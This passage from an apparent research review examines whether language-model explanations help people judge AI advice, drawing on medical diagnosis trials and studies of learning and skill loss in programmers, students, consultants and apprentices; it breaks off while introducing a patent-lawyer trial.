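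Marusich and colleagues tested explanations meant to be extremely persuasive, which used exaggerated and even manipulative language. People followed them no more than neutral ones, and if anything, reliance declined. A fluent explanation that reads like a competent textbook may mislead readers more than one that reads like an advertisement, because it gives them no reason to be suspicious.

The evidence on length is weaker because none of these experiments varied length alone. Marusich and colleagues kept their explanations to similar lengths, and Kim and colleagues capped theirs at 180 words. The closest comparison is in Palod and colleagues' experiment, where people accepted more answers with the full reasoning than with the shorter summary, both when the answers were right (75.0% against 66.0%) and when they were wrong (54.0% against 51.0%). However, the two texts also differed in style.

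Simply seeing text might reassure people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models to stand in for human readers of energy forecasts. The simulated readers' confidence rose when text accompanied the forecast, whatever the text contained. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with humans before drawing conclusions about them.

### How well the cost of checking explains the results

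Most of these findings fit the idea that explanations help when checking is easy. One-sided explanations did not help people reject wrong answers to exam problems they couldn't solve, or wrong predictions that no stated reason could confirm or rule out. People caught more errors when they had links or visible contradictions, which they could check quickly. Written reasons helped students with written arguments, where they could compare each reason with the passage, but had no detectable benefit for problems involving shapes.

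The law-school result fits the hypothesis less well than it seems to. Bansal and colleagues had also used logical reasoning questions, and Fok and Weld classed the explanations in that study as ones that don't allow checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought reading such an explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. On that view, explanations shouldn't have helped Cohen and colleagues' students either, yet they helped a great deal. One possible reason is that newer models write clearer explanations. The students did rate the model's explanations as clearer than the experts' (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5), and did better with them. But the hypothesis can't be proved wrong if researchers can decide that an explanation was easy to check only after seeing that it helped.

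It also requires that checking reveal an error when the answer is wrong. This condition is easy to overlook with mazes, because a false route hits a wall. But every multiplication in the solution that makes Shawna's father 75 is correct. To find the mistake, a reader has to go back to the question and work out what it asks, which is most of the work of solving it. An explanation can therefore be easy to check line by line even when the mistake is hard to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether a justification helps people judge if the answer is correct.

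In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong on 40% or 50% of the questions, which gave people a good reason to check its answers. If a chatbot is wrong only once in 50 answers, checking is much less likely to reveal an error, and people may not think it worth even five seconds to open a link.

A better test would set in advance how long it takes people to find the answer and to check the explanation. Researchers could choose factual questions that a document answers, and make the document either one page or 40 pages long. The AI's explanation would link either to the exact sentence that settles the question or to the whole document. The researchers would first time a separate group on both tasks, so that nobody could later redefine what counts as quick. Some participants would get an equally long and fluent explanation with no link, and others only the answer.

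If people accept wrong answers mainly because checking takes effort, the link to the exact sentence should help them reject wrong answers most when the document is long, without making them reject more right ones. If they still accept wrong answers that a five-second check would expose, fluency or inattention is a more likely explanation than effort.

The researchers should run the test with an AI that is wrong half the time and again with one that is wrong one time in ten. The second version would need far more people. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrong answers that people reject, each group would have to make roughly 300 judgements of wrong answers. If each person answers 20 questions, two of them with wrong advice, each group needs at least 150 people, several times as many as Palod and colleagues or Cohen and colleagues had.

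## Do explanations improve professionals' decisions?

Professionals should be better able than the public to use a model's reasons because they can compare them with what they already know. Two large medical trials published in 2026 tested this, and their results appear to conflict. Radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a model reasoned step by step. Primary care physicians assessing skin diseases gained no more from a model's explanations than from its prediction alone.

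### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues ran the radiology trial in late 2025 with 101 radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. The 20 cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each included a few lines of case history and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for years developed pain in it. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4's step-by-step output linked the long blindness, the mass and the other growths, and gave the correct diagnosis, but its ranked list of five diagnoses put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma.

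Over all 20 cases, the results were:

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 75% | 5.0 points |
| A ranked list of five, with short justifications | 65% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

The list's accuracy rises to 80% if a correct diagnosis anywhere among the five counts. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. Its 7.2-point lead over the bare diagnosis was also barely significant (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

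Some of that lead probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists agreed with its correct diagnoses about 90% of the time. When its diagnosis was wrong, about 30% of them gave the same wrong answer, so at most about 70% were right, and perhaps far fewer. One more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 would therefore add between 1 and 4.5 percentage points to the radiologists' accuracy.

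Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the bare diagnosis (P = 0.016). Second, they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, but the researchers found no significant effect. Leaving out the cases where the format most affected the advice makes this comparison fairer but less able to detect a benefit.

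The lead of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis also looks less secure after adjusting for the doctors' characteristics, such as their experience and familiarity with medical AI. Spitzer and colleagues report an adjusted lead of 7.0 points, which is no longer significant at the usual level (P = 0.081). However, they give the same figures for a comparison with the control group, so these may describe the bare diagnosis's lead over no AI. In that case, the adjusted lead of step-by-step reasoning would be about 8 points (15.1 minus 7.0), and it is unclear whether it was significant.

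The lead shrank to 2.5 points in another analysis, which adjusted for decision time and for the length of the model's output and the doctors' answers. This adjustment probably goes too far. The step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words and the bare ones 63, so adjusting for length also removes some of the effect of the explanation itself.

### Where the radiologists' gain came from

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning worked because it let doctors spot the model's mistakes. Their figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to this. Each range below covers outputs whose explanations were correct and outputs whose explanations were not:

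| What radiologists saw | Right diagnosis accepted | Wrong diagnosis overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning | 81.2% to 90.1% | 69.4% to 75.0% |
| Ranked list | 75.0% to 87.7% | 20.0% to 36.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% to 94.0% | 69.6% |

Radiologists did far better with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but they overrode wrong diagnoses about as often when they had almost no reasoning to read. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making correct diagnoses more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

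Surprisingly, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses most often (94.0%) when the step-by-step explanation contained an error, slightly more often than when it was sound. They may have recognised the disease themselves and ignored the faulty reasoning, or they may not have read it closely.

The ranked list did very badly, even though doctors routinely think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diseases look like a complete set of possibilities, so doctors stop searching for others. In the case of the woman with eye pain, the right diagnosis was not on the list. The researchers add that a list may suit a more accurate model, which would leave out the right diagnosis less often.

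### Skin images, with the diagnosis fixed in advance

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to judge 12 photographs of skin. After a short lesson on telling melanomas from harmless moles, the lay people decided which of the two each photograph showed. The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diseases in their own words.

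An image-recognition program supplied the predictions, and participants saw them with one of four kinds of support:

- the bare prediction, with the program's confidence in it
- a heat map of the areas that mattered most to the prediction
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images

The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis that the program had predicted, right or wrong, and asked it for the reasons. These explanations were strictly post-hoc, so adding them could not change the accuracy of the advice. The trial therefore isolates the effect of explanations better than the radiology trial does.

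The study first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The preprint has more detail, but the main results seem to be the same in both versions. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu reports that lay people's largest gain and loss were about 13% and 21%, which match the preprint's 13.4 and 21.1 points. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* likewise reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

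### What explanations did for lay people

The lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% of the time with it. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but hardly changed on melanomas.

The kind of support made a difference in both directions. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
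|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of support that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if support made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. Xu and colleagues found that people's results depended significantly more on the AI being right when they saw written explanations than when they saw only the prediction (P = 0.035). The explanations' overall advantage of 2.9 points was not significant (P = 0.10).

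The written explanations rarely contained anything made up. In one case, the program misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign that the lay people had just learned to look for, so checking the explanation against the photograph would only have made the wrong answer more convincing.

### How accurate the AI has to be

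Whether lay people are better off with explanations depends on how often the AI is right. If p is its accuracy, then

net gain = p × (gain when it is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when it is wrong)

Each lay person saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, so p was 10/12. For written explanations, that gives 13.4 × 10/12 − 21.1 × 2/12, or about 7.7 points. The same calculation for predictions without explanations gives about 4.7, close to the measured 4.8.

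Compared with the bare prediction, an explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts a further 6.5 when it is wrong. The two effects balance when the AI's accuracy, p, is about 58% (4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)). Below that accuracy, explanations do worse than the bare prediction.

An AI that inaccurate would not be worth consulting. By the same formula, people do worse with written explanations than with no AI when the AI's accuracy is below about 61%, and worse with the bare prediction when it is below about 63%. On these figures, explanations beat the bare prediction whenever the AI is accurate enough to help.

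The calculation assumes that the gains and losses stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, but people who notice frequent mistakes may start to discount what they read. All the measurements come from an AI that was right ten times in twelve, so the 58% figure is far from anything Xu and colleagues observed.

It also counts every mistake equally. When ten of twelve predictions are right, explanations prevent about 3.7 mistakes for every extra one they cause. If an extra mistake does more than 3.7 times as much harm as a prevented one would have done, people are better off with the prediction alone. That could easily happen if most of the prevented mistakes are false alarms about moles and some of the extra ones are melanomas that people dismiss.

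### Physicians with little to lose

The physicians' results look very different. Their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and every kind of support improved it:

| Support | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 25.8 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points |
| Similar photographs | 21.0 points |
| Written explanation | 17.7 points |

Written explanations came last, 8.1 points behind the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse to 4 points better. The trial shows that explanations gave these physicians no large advantage, but not whether they did harm.

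When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever support they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the errors, and Zewe goes further and describes clinicians as having caught them. The figures do not establish either claim, because a physician who would have got a case wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by following bad advice.

The physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in all, two or three each. If they would have got 11.5% of those cases right on their own, wrong advice could have overturned only about 44 correct answers, or about 11 for each kind of support. To show that physicians resisted wrong advice, the researchers would need to report how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had believed before.

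The comparison with lay people is also uneven, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The lay people chose between two answers and were right most of the time before they saw any advice, so the advice could lead them to change many correct answers to wrong ones. To compare people on the same task, the researchers gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

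That is better evidence that expertise protects people, but it rests partly on an awkward measure. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got some cases right when the AI was right and none right when it was wrong. A student who ignored the AI's wrong predictions but made different mistakes on those cases would also count as deferential. This may partly explain why deferential participants scored lower before they saw any advice.

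### Confidence, and who answers first

Written explanations appeared to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. This benefit held even when the AI was wrong, while the other kinds of support weakened the link between confidence and accuracy in those cases. For lay people, written explanations also weakened that link when the AI was wrong.

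A physician who knows when they are unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient, so this could matter more than a few points of accuracy. But a correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies only about 26 data points. Another trial should confirm the correlation before anyone designs software around it.

Half the participants saw the AI's prediction before answering, and the rest answered first, which is a simple form of cognitive forcing. The two groups' final answers were equally accurate. Among physicians who read written explanations, however, seeing the AI first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any kind of support. Xu calls this deference particularly strong in Columbia DBMI's account, but with 153 physicians in eight groups, the increase amounts to about four people.

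Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, think explanations may work best at the start. They cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses, while suggestions that arrived after doctors had formed a first idea did little. The radiologists in their own study gave one diagnosis per case and did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Both research groups could be right if early explanations make doctors follow advice more, because that would raise accuracy when the model is good and lower it when the model is bad.

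### Why the two trials differ

The most important difference between the trials may be how the researchers produced the explanations. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 reasoned before giving a diagnosis, which may have improved both the diagnosis and the radiologists' use of it. The radiologists therefore received slightly better advice along with fuller reasons. In the skin trial, GPT-4V could only justify a diagnosis that was already fixed, so its explanations added only reasons, which physicians saw as short bullet points.

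The studies also differed in what physicians could check the explanations against. The radiology cases included a written history, so a sentence about long-standing blindness was easy to verify. The skin trial provided only a photograph. Several diseases may cause a rash with a scaly border, so confirming that the border is scaly does little to help a physician who can't tell those diseases apart.

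The two groups also differed in expertise, as the radiologists were working in their own field while the primary care physicians were far outside theirs. Compared with having no AI, specialists in the radiology trial who looked at cases from their own specialty gained 13.0 points with step-by-step reasoning and 7.9 with the diagnosis alone. Explanations may be most useful to people who know enough to follow up the model's reasons but would not have thought of them unaided. It would be too simple to conclude that explanations help only people who know little, or only people who know a lot.

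*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* provides some evidence that explanations help dermatologists. The 76 dermatologists in the study scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations. The score averages their accuracy on patients with and without melanoma. The overall improvement was significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations, 22 stayed the same and 34 did better.

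The trials also contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The radiology trial is compatible with explanations improving accuracy by 0.3 to 14.2 points over the bare diagnosis, and the skin trial with any benefit up to about 4 points. A benefit between 0.3 and about 4 points would fit both, as would the dermatologists' 2.8. The tasks are too different to pool the results properly, but the evidence fits a modest gain in doctors' accuracy better than a large benefit or none.

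### Specialists and convincing citations

A convincing mistake can mislead doctors even in their own field. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions each to 46 physicians working in dermatology, all but three of whom had finished their specialist training. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA, along with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

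Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
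| None did | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the citations seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Doctors who read the evidence could therefore still be misled by it.

Trusting the citations was still reasonable. The first row covers 144 disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right. The physicians' final answers were right in 101 of them, but always siding with CORA would have given 121 right answers. Even where no citation seemed to help, siding with CORA would have given 50 right answers out of 75, compared with the physicians' 40. On accuracy alone, these specialists should have deferred to CORA more often, including when its citations misled them.

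The worrying figure is based on only 23 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked supportive. Physicians may already have been less sure of their own answers on those questions. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement or harm came from the citations. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them.

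### Lawyers, auditors and accountants

Most of this research studies doctors. We know of no comparable experiment from 2025 or 2026 with practising lawyers, auditors or accountants, though one may exist. The closest is Cohen and colleagues' test with questions from the law-school admission exam (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, revised 2026). Explanations helped a great deal, but the participants were university students, and the questions test reasoning without requiring any knowledge of law.

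Explanations may help lawyers more than doctors looking at photographs, because a lawyer who reads that a contract fails under a certain statute can look up the statute and check whether it applies. This only helps if the lawyer does look it up, and Chanda and colleagues found that even a relevant passage can mislead expert physicians.

The effect of explanations would be harder to test in auditing than in medicine, where a biopsy can settle what a patient had. If an auditor accepts a manager's email as credible evidence of new financing, and the financing later falls through for reasons nobody could have foreseen, that doesn't make the judgement a bad one. Researchers would need a panel of experienced auditors to decide which judgements were sound, and the members of such panels often disagree.

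### Better decisions without better judgement

Even if explanations raise doctors' accuracy by a few points, the doctors may not be exercising better judgement. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, with or without its help, so they could have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

Professional judgement includes seeing when advice is wrong, and step-by-step reasoning did not visibly improve this compared with the diagnosis alone. It also includes answering for the decision, which none of these trials tested. Nobody asked the radiologists to defend a diagnosis to a colleague or to say which of the model's reasons they had relied on. The trials also cannot show what doctors could do after losing access to the model.

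Most research on language models in medicine would miss this difference. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. They want researchers to report results separately for cases where the doctor and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong.

A trial could easily go further. It could attach a faulty reason to some correct diagnoses, as GPT-4 did by accident, and ask doctors to mark any reason they would not endorse. Doctors who accepted the diagnosis but marked the reason as faulty would be showing judgement. Doctors who accepted both would score the same for accuracy, and their patients would do just as well, but they would have endorsed a faulty reason for the diagnosis.

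## Do people keep the skill when the model is taken away?

Some experiments, unlike the trials with doctors, have tested people after taking the model away. These experiments have mostly studied people who are still learning, such as pupils, students and programmers using an unfamiliar tool.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them working professionals, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting off the seconds while other parts of it run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution.

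Participants spent up to 35 minutes on the tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 50% and the others about 65%, a difference of 4.15 of the 27 points (p = 0.010). People with the assistant weren't significantly faster on average (p = 0.391), but they all finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People working alone had run into a median of three errors and had to fix them, while people with the assistant had run into one. The assistant's users therefore seem to have fallen furthest behind in the skill they would need to check its work.

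### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the assistant's users into six patterns:

| What people did | People | Quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
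| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The description of Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), states that AI lowered scores "except when used for explanations rather than delegation". The experiment can't establish that explanations protected people's learning, as this wording implies. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose how to use it. Someone who asks why code works may be more curious or more able to begin with, and might have scored well whatever help they had. The groups who used the assistant in different ways are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

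Asking for an explanation did not clearly separate high scorers from low scorers, either. Of the 25 people recorded using the assistant, 21 asked for at least one explanation, so at least eight of the 12 low scorers must have done so. The high scorers seem to have differed in how consistently they tried to understand the code. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it, which also suggests that thinking matters more than visible activity.

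Even if the pattern scores are accurate, explanations mostly kept people scoring about the same as those who didn't have the assistant. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, compared with about 65% for the group without the assistant.

### Never learning a skill and losing one

The programmers had no skill with Trio to begin with, so at worst the assistant kept them from gaining it. Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call this never-skilling. Deskilling, by contrast, is the loss through disuse of a skill a person already had.

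In Fan's notation, K₀ is a person's unaided ability before using AI, and K₁ is their unaided ability afterwards. If someone never learns, K₁ is about equal to K₀, even though practice without AI would have raised their ability. If someone is losing a skill, K₁ is below K₀.

Never learning a skill and losing it can look the same when the model fails. Suppose a junior and a senior radiologist both miss a tapeworm infection. The junior never learned the signs, while the senior once knew them but has relied on the model for years. The senior may recover the skill with some practice, but the junior would have to learn it for the first time. The hospital may not notice this gap in the junior's training until the senior radiologists have retired.

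Researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI to show that AI stops people from learning a skill. To show that it erodes a skill people already have, they need to know how good those people were before they began to rely on it.

### Trials that assigned the kind of help

People who choose explanations may differ from people who choose answers, so a better test assigns the kind of help at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some pupils used GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints without giving the answer. A third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

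*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a comparison of pupils who practised with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor or without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used GPT Base scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

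The trial is strong evidence that the design of a tool affects learning, but GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than one way. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most pupils with GPT Base just asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor's users may have done better because they had to think, or because the teachers' material prevented many of these mistakes. The trial compared answers with hints, so it doesn't show whether pupils would have learned from correct answers with reasons.

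In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) more directly tested the effect of giving reasons. They gave about 1,200 people two practice problems. eSpark Learning's *Research Roundup* compares these to problems on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Some people saw only the correct answer, while others also read a language model's explanation. The researchers also varied whether people had to attempt the problem first. After a one-minute break, everyone answered two similar new problems without help.

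People who had read explanations did better on the new problems than people who had seen only the answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had made their own attempt first. This fits what Gajos and Mamykina found when people answered before reading feedback, and it is some of the most direct evidence that people learn more from a model's explanations than from its answers alone. But the test came after one minute, so it can't show whether anyone remembered the method the next day.

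In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people learned less than those given correct explanations, but more than those shown only the right answer. A solution with a multiplication error can still teach the right method. One based on a misreading of the question, like the solution in which Shawna's father is 75, might do more harm, and this result is not evidence that such errors are harmless.

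### Should the model wait?

Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that a model should let people try before it explains. Other trials give this advice less support, including several that Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe in a November 2026 Stanford University review of research on AI in education.

In a study by Singh and others, 97 graduate students practised writing hints for faulty code. Some could get GPT-4's suggestions whenever they wanted, and others only after submitting their own. The two groups did not differ significantly on the learning tests afterwards. In a study by Fischer and others, 334 German university students studied economics for 25 minutes. Those who could use a chatbot from the start outperformed those who had to wait ten minutes for it, and both groups outperformed students who had only the textbook.

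Cao and others gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some students got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others first got encouragement and hints. Those who got the answer immediately scored higher on the later test, although those who got hints reported more mental effort.

This seems to conflict with the trial in Turkey, where the tool that withheld answers did better. Walker and colleagues point out that teachers provided the guidance in GPT Tutor, whereas GPT-5 generated the hints in the later study and eventually revealed the answers. The students in the later study also got feedback on their own work, while most of the Turkish pupils with GPT Base asked for the answer without doing any work themselves. So learners may not need the model to hide the answer if they have made a real attempt before seeing it.

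One other experiment in the review, by Blasco and Charisi, compared two chatbots in a one-hour session with 122 high school pupils in Belgium and Spain. The chatbot that gave step-by-step reasoning improved performance more than the one that gave only solutions. Like Kumar and colleagues' study, this supports explanations over bare answers but doesn't show that reading explanations is better than practising without AI.

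### Giving up sooner

People may do worse after losing the model partly because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). They paid everyone a flat fee and let them skip any question.

In the first experiment, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, and it would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning, and they had to do three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

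This comparison was probably unfair to the AI group. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying GPT-5's answers. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked solutions to that test, then took it away, so that both groups had to adjust to a change on the screen. The gap shrank to six points, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%, but it was still significant. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was not significant.

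The third experiment used reading questions, and the AI group again did worse afterwards (76% against 89%). They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the other group.

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people how they had mainly used the AI:

| Group | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
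| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

As with the programmers who sought explanations, people who used AI for hints did about as well as people who never had it. Liu and colleagues note that people chose how to use the AI, so the AI may not have caused the differences. Their table supports this caution, because people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the problems and people who never had it solved 77%, although both groups worked alone. The most likely reason is that able or confident people are more willing to work without help. The groups scored about equally on the test at the start, but it had only three easy sums, so it couldn't measure ability well.

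Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. Both explanations seem plausible, but nobody in these experiments lost anything by skipping a question. A trainee whose job depends on the answer has much more reason to keep going. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect would last hours or days.

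A smaller study of logic puzzles gives some support to the idea that lost practice is the problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to put six objects in order using clues. During the middle part of the session, some could accept a small penalty to have the AI reveal where one object went, without giving reasons. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but the number of times they asked made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for that independent effort.

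The AI itself had weak effects. When help was easy to get, people improved less than those with no AI, but the difference didn't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the final part, they placed as many objects correctly as everyone else but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had AI.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

People often use chatbots to understand broader subjects than fractions and puzzles, which have short answers. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations between 152 people in the United States and India and a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They discussed political issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment. The chatbot could draw on news articles and was told to act as a tutor, guiding people through the questions without giving final answers. People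 answered the same questions before and after each conversation.

People's confidence in their understanding rose more when explanations made up a larger share of the chatbot's text. Only part of this increase was associated with signs of reflection in what people wrote, so some people may have become more confident simply from being given explanations.

More explanation went with larger gains in confidence but, indirectly, with smaller gains in knowledge (z = −2.25). Explanation was linked to knowledge only through engagement, which the researchers measured by counting words in users' messages that suggest reasoning or uncertainty.

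This is a correlation, since nobody assigned the chatbot to explain more in some conversations than in others, and it may have explained most to the people who were struggling. Word counts are also a crude measure of thought, because someone can understand an argument and reply "ok". But the result is a reason not to judge explanations by how well people feel they have understood. Walker and colleagues likewise found that students often reported a better experience with AI even when they had learned no more.

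### Consultants and apprentices

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether AI lets staff do work they couldn't do before. They recruited 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, 487 of whom submitted work. Most had no coding experience. The researchers gave them data science tasks that ChatGPT could explain well but couldn't solve by itself. Some consultants had ChatGPT and brief training in using it. The others had similar training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

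The consultants with ChatGPT outperformed those without it by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. The researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group knew more. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while someone is wearing it.

This result is less gloomy than the programmers' lower quiz scores, because the consultants don't appear to have learned less than their colleagues. They did much better work but gained nothing lasting from it. They were also worse than the other group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which is more worrying for professional judgement. Hours of successful work with the tool had apparently made them overestimate it.

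A more encouraging trial, *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, October 2026), studied 673 German apprentices in their final year of information technology training. Some could use ChatGPT for three work tasks, two of which were deliberately beyond their training. ChatGPT raised their scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. Immediately after each task, all the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks.

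This trial had better results than the one with programmers partly because the comparison groups differed. The apprentices without ChatGPT had no internet access, to match the conditions of their vocational exams, while the programmers without AI could search the web. Many apprentices could do little with the harder tasks alone, and ChatGPT made them more likely to submit an answer. Someone who can't start a task has little chance to learn from it, so even imperfect help may be useful. The programmers were experienced enough to work out Trio without AI, and using the assistant gave them less practice at doing so.

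Both trials tested people the same day, and neither assigned some people to read explanations and others only to receive answers.

### Junior and senior lawyers

A three-month trial with patent lawyers suggests that experience affects whether people keep the skill they gain. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter about AI and work, reports that the economist David Autor and colleagues studied 133 lawyers at 11 firms. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers drafted parts of patents and criticised existing drafts, with and without AI, at the start and again three months later. Raters who didn't know which lawyers had used AI scored the work.

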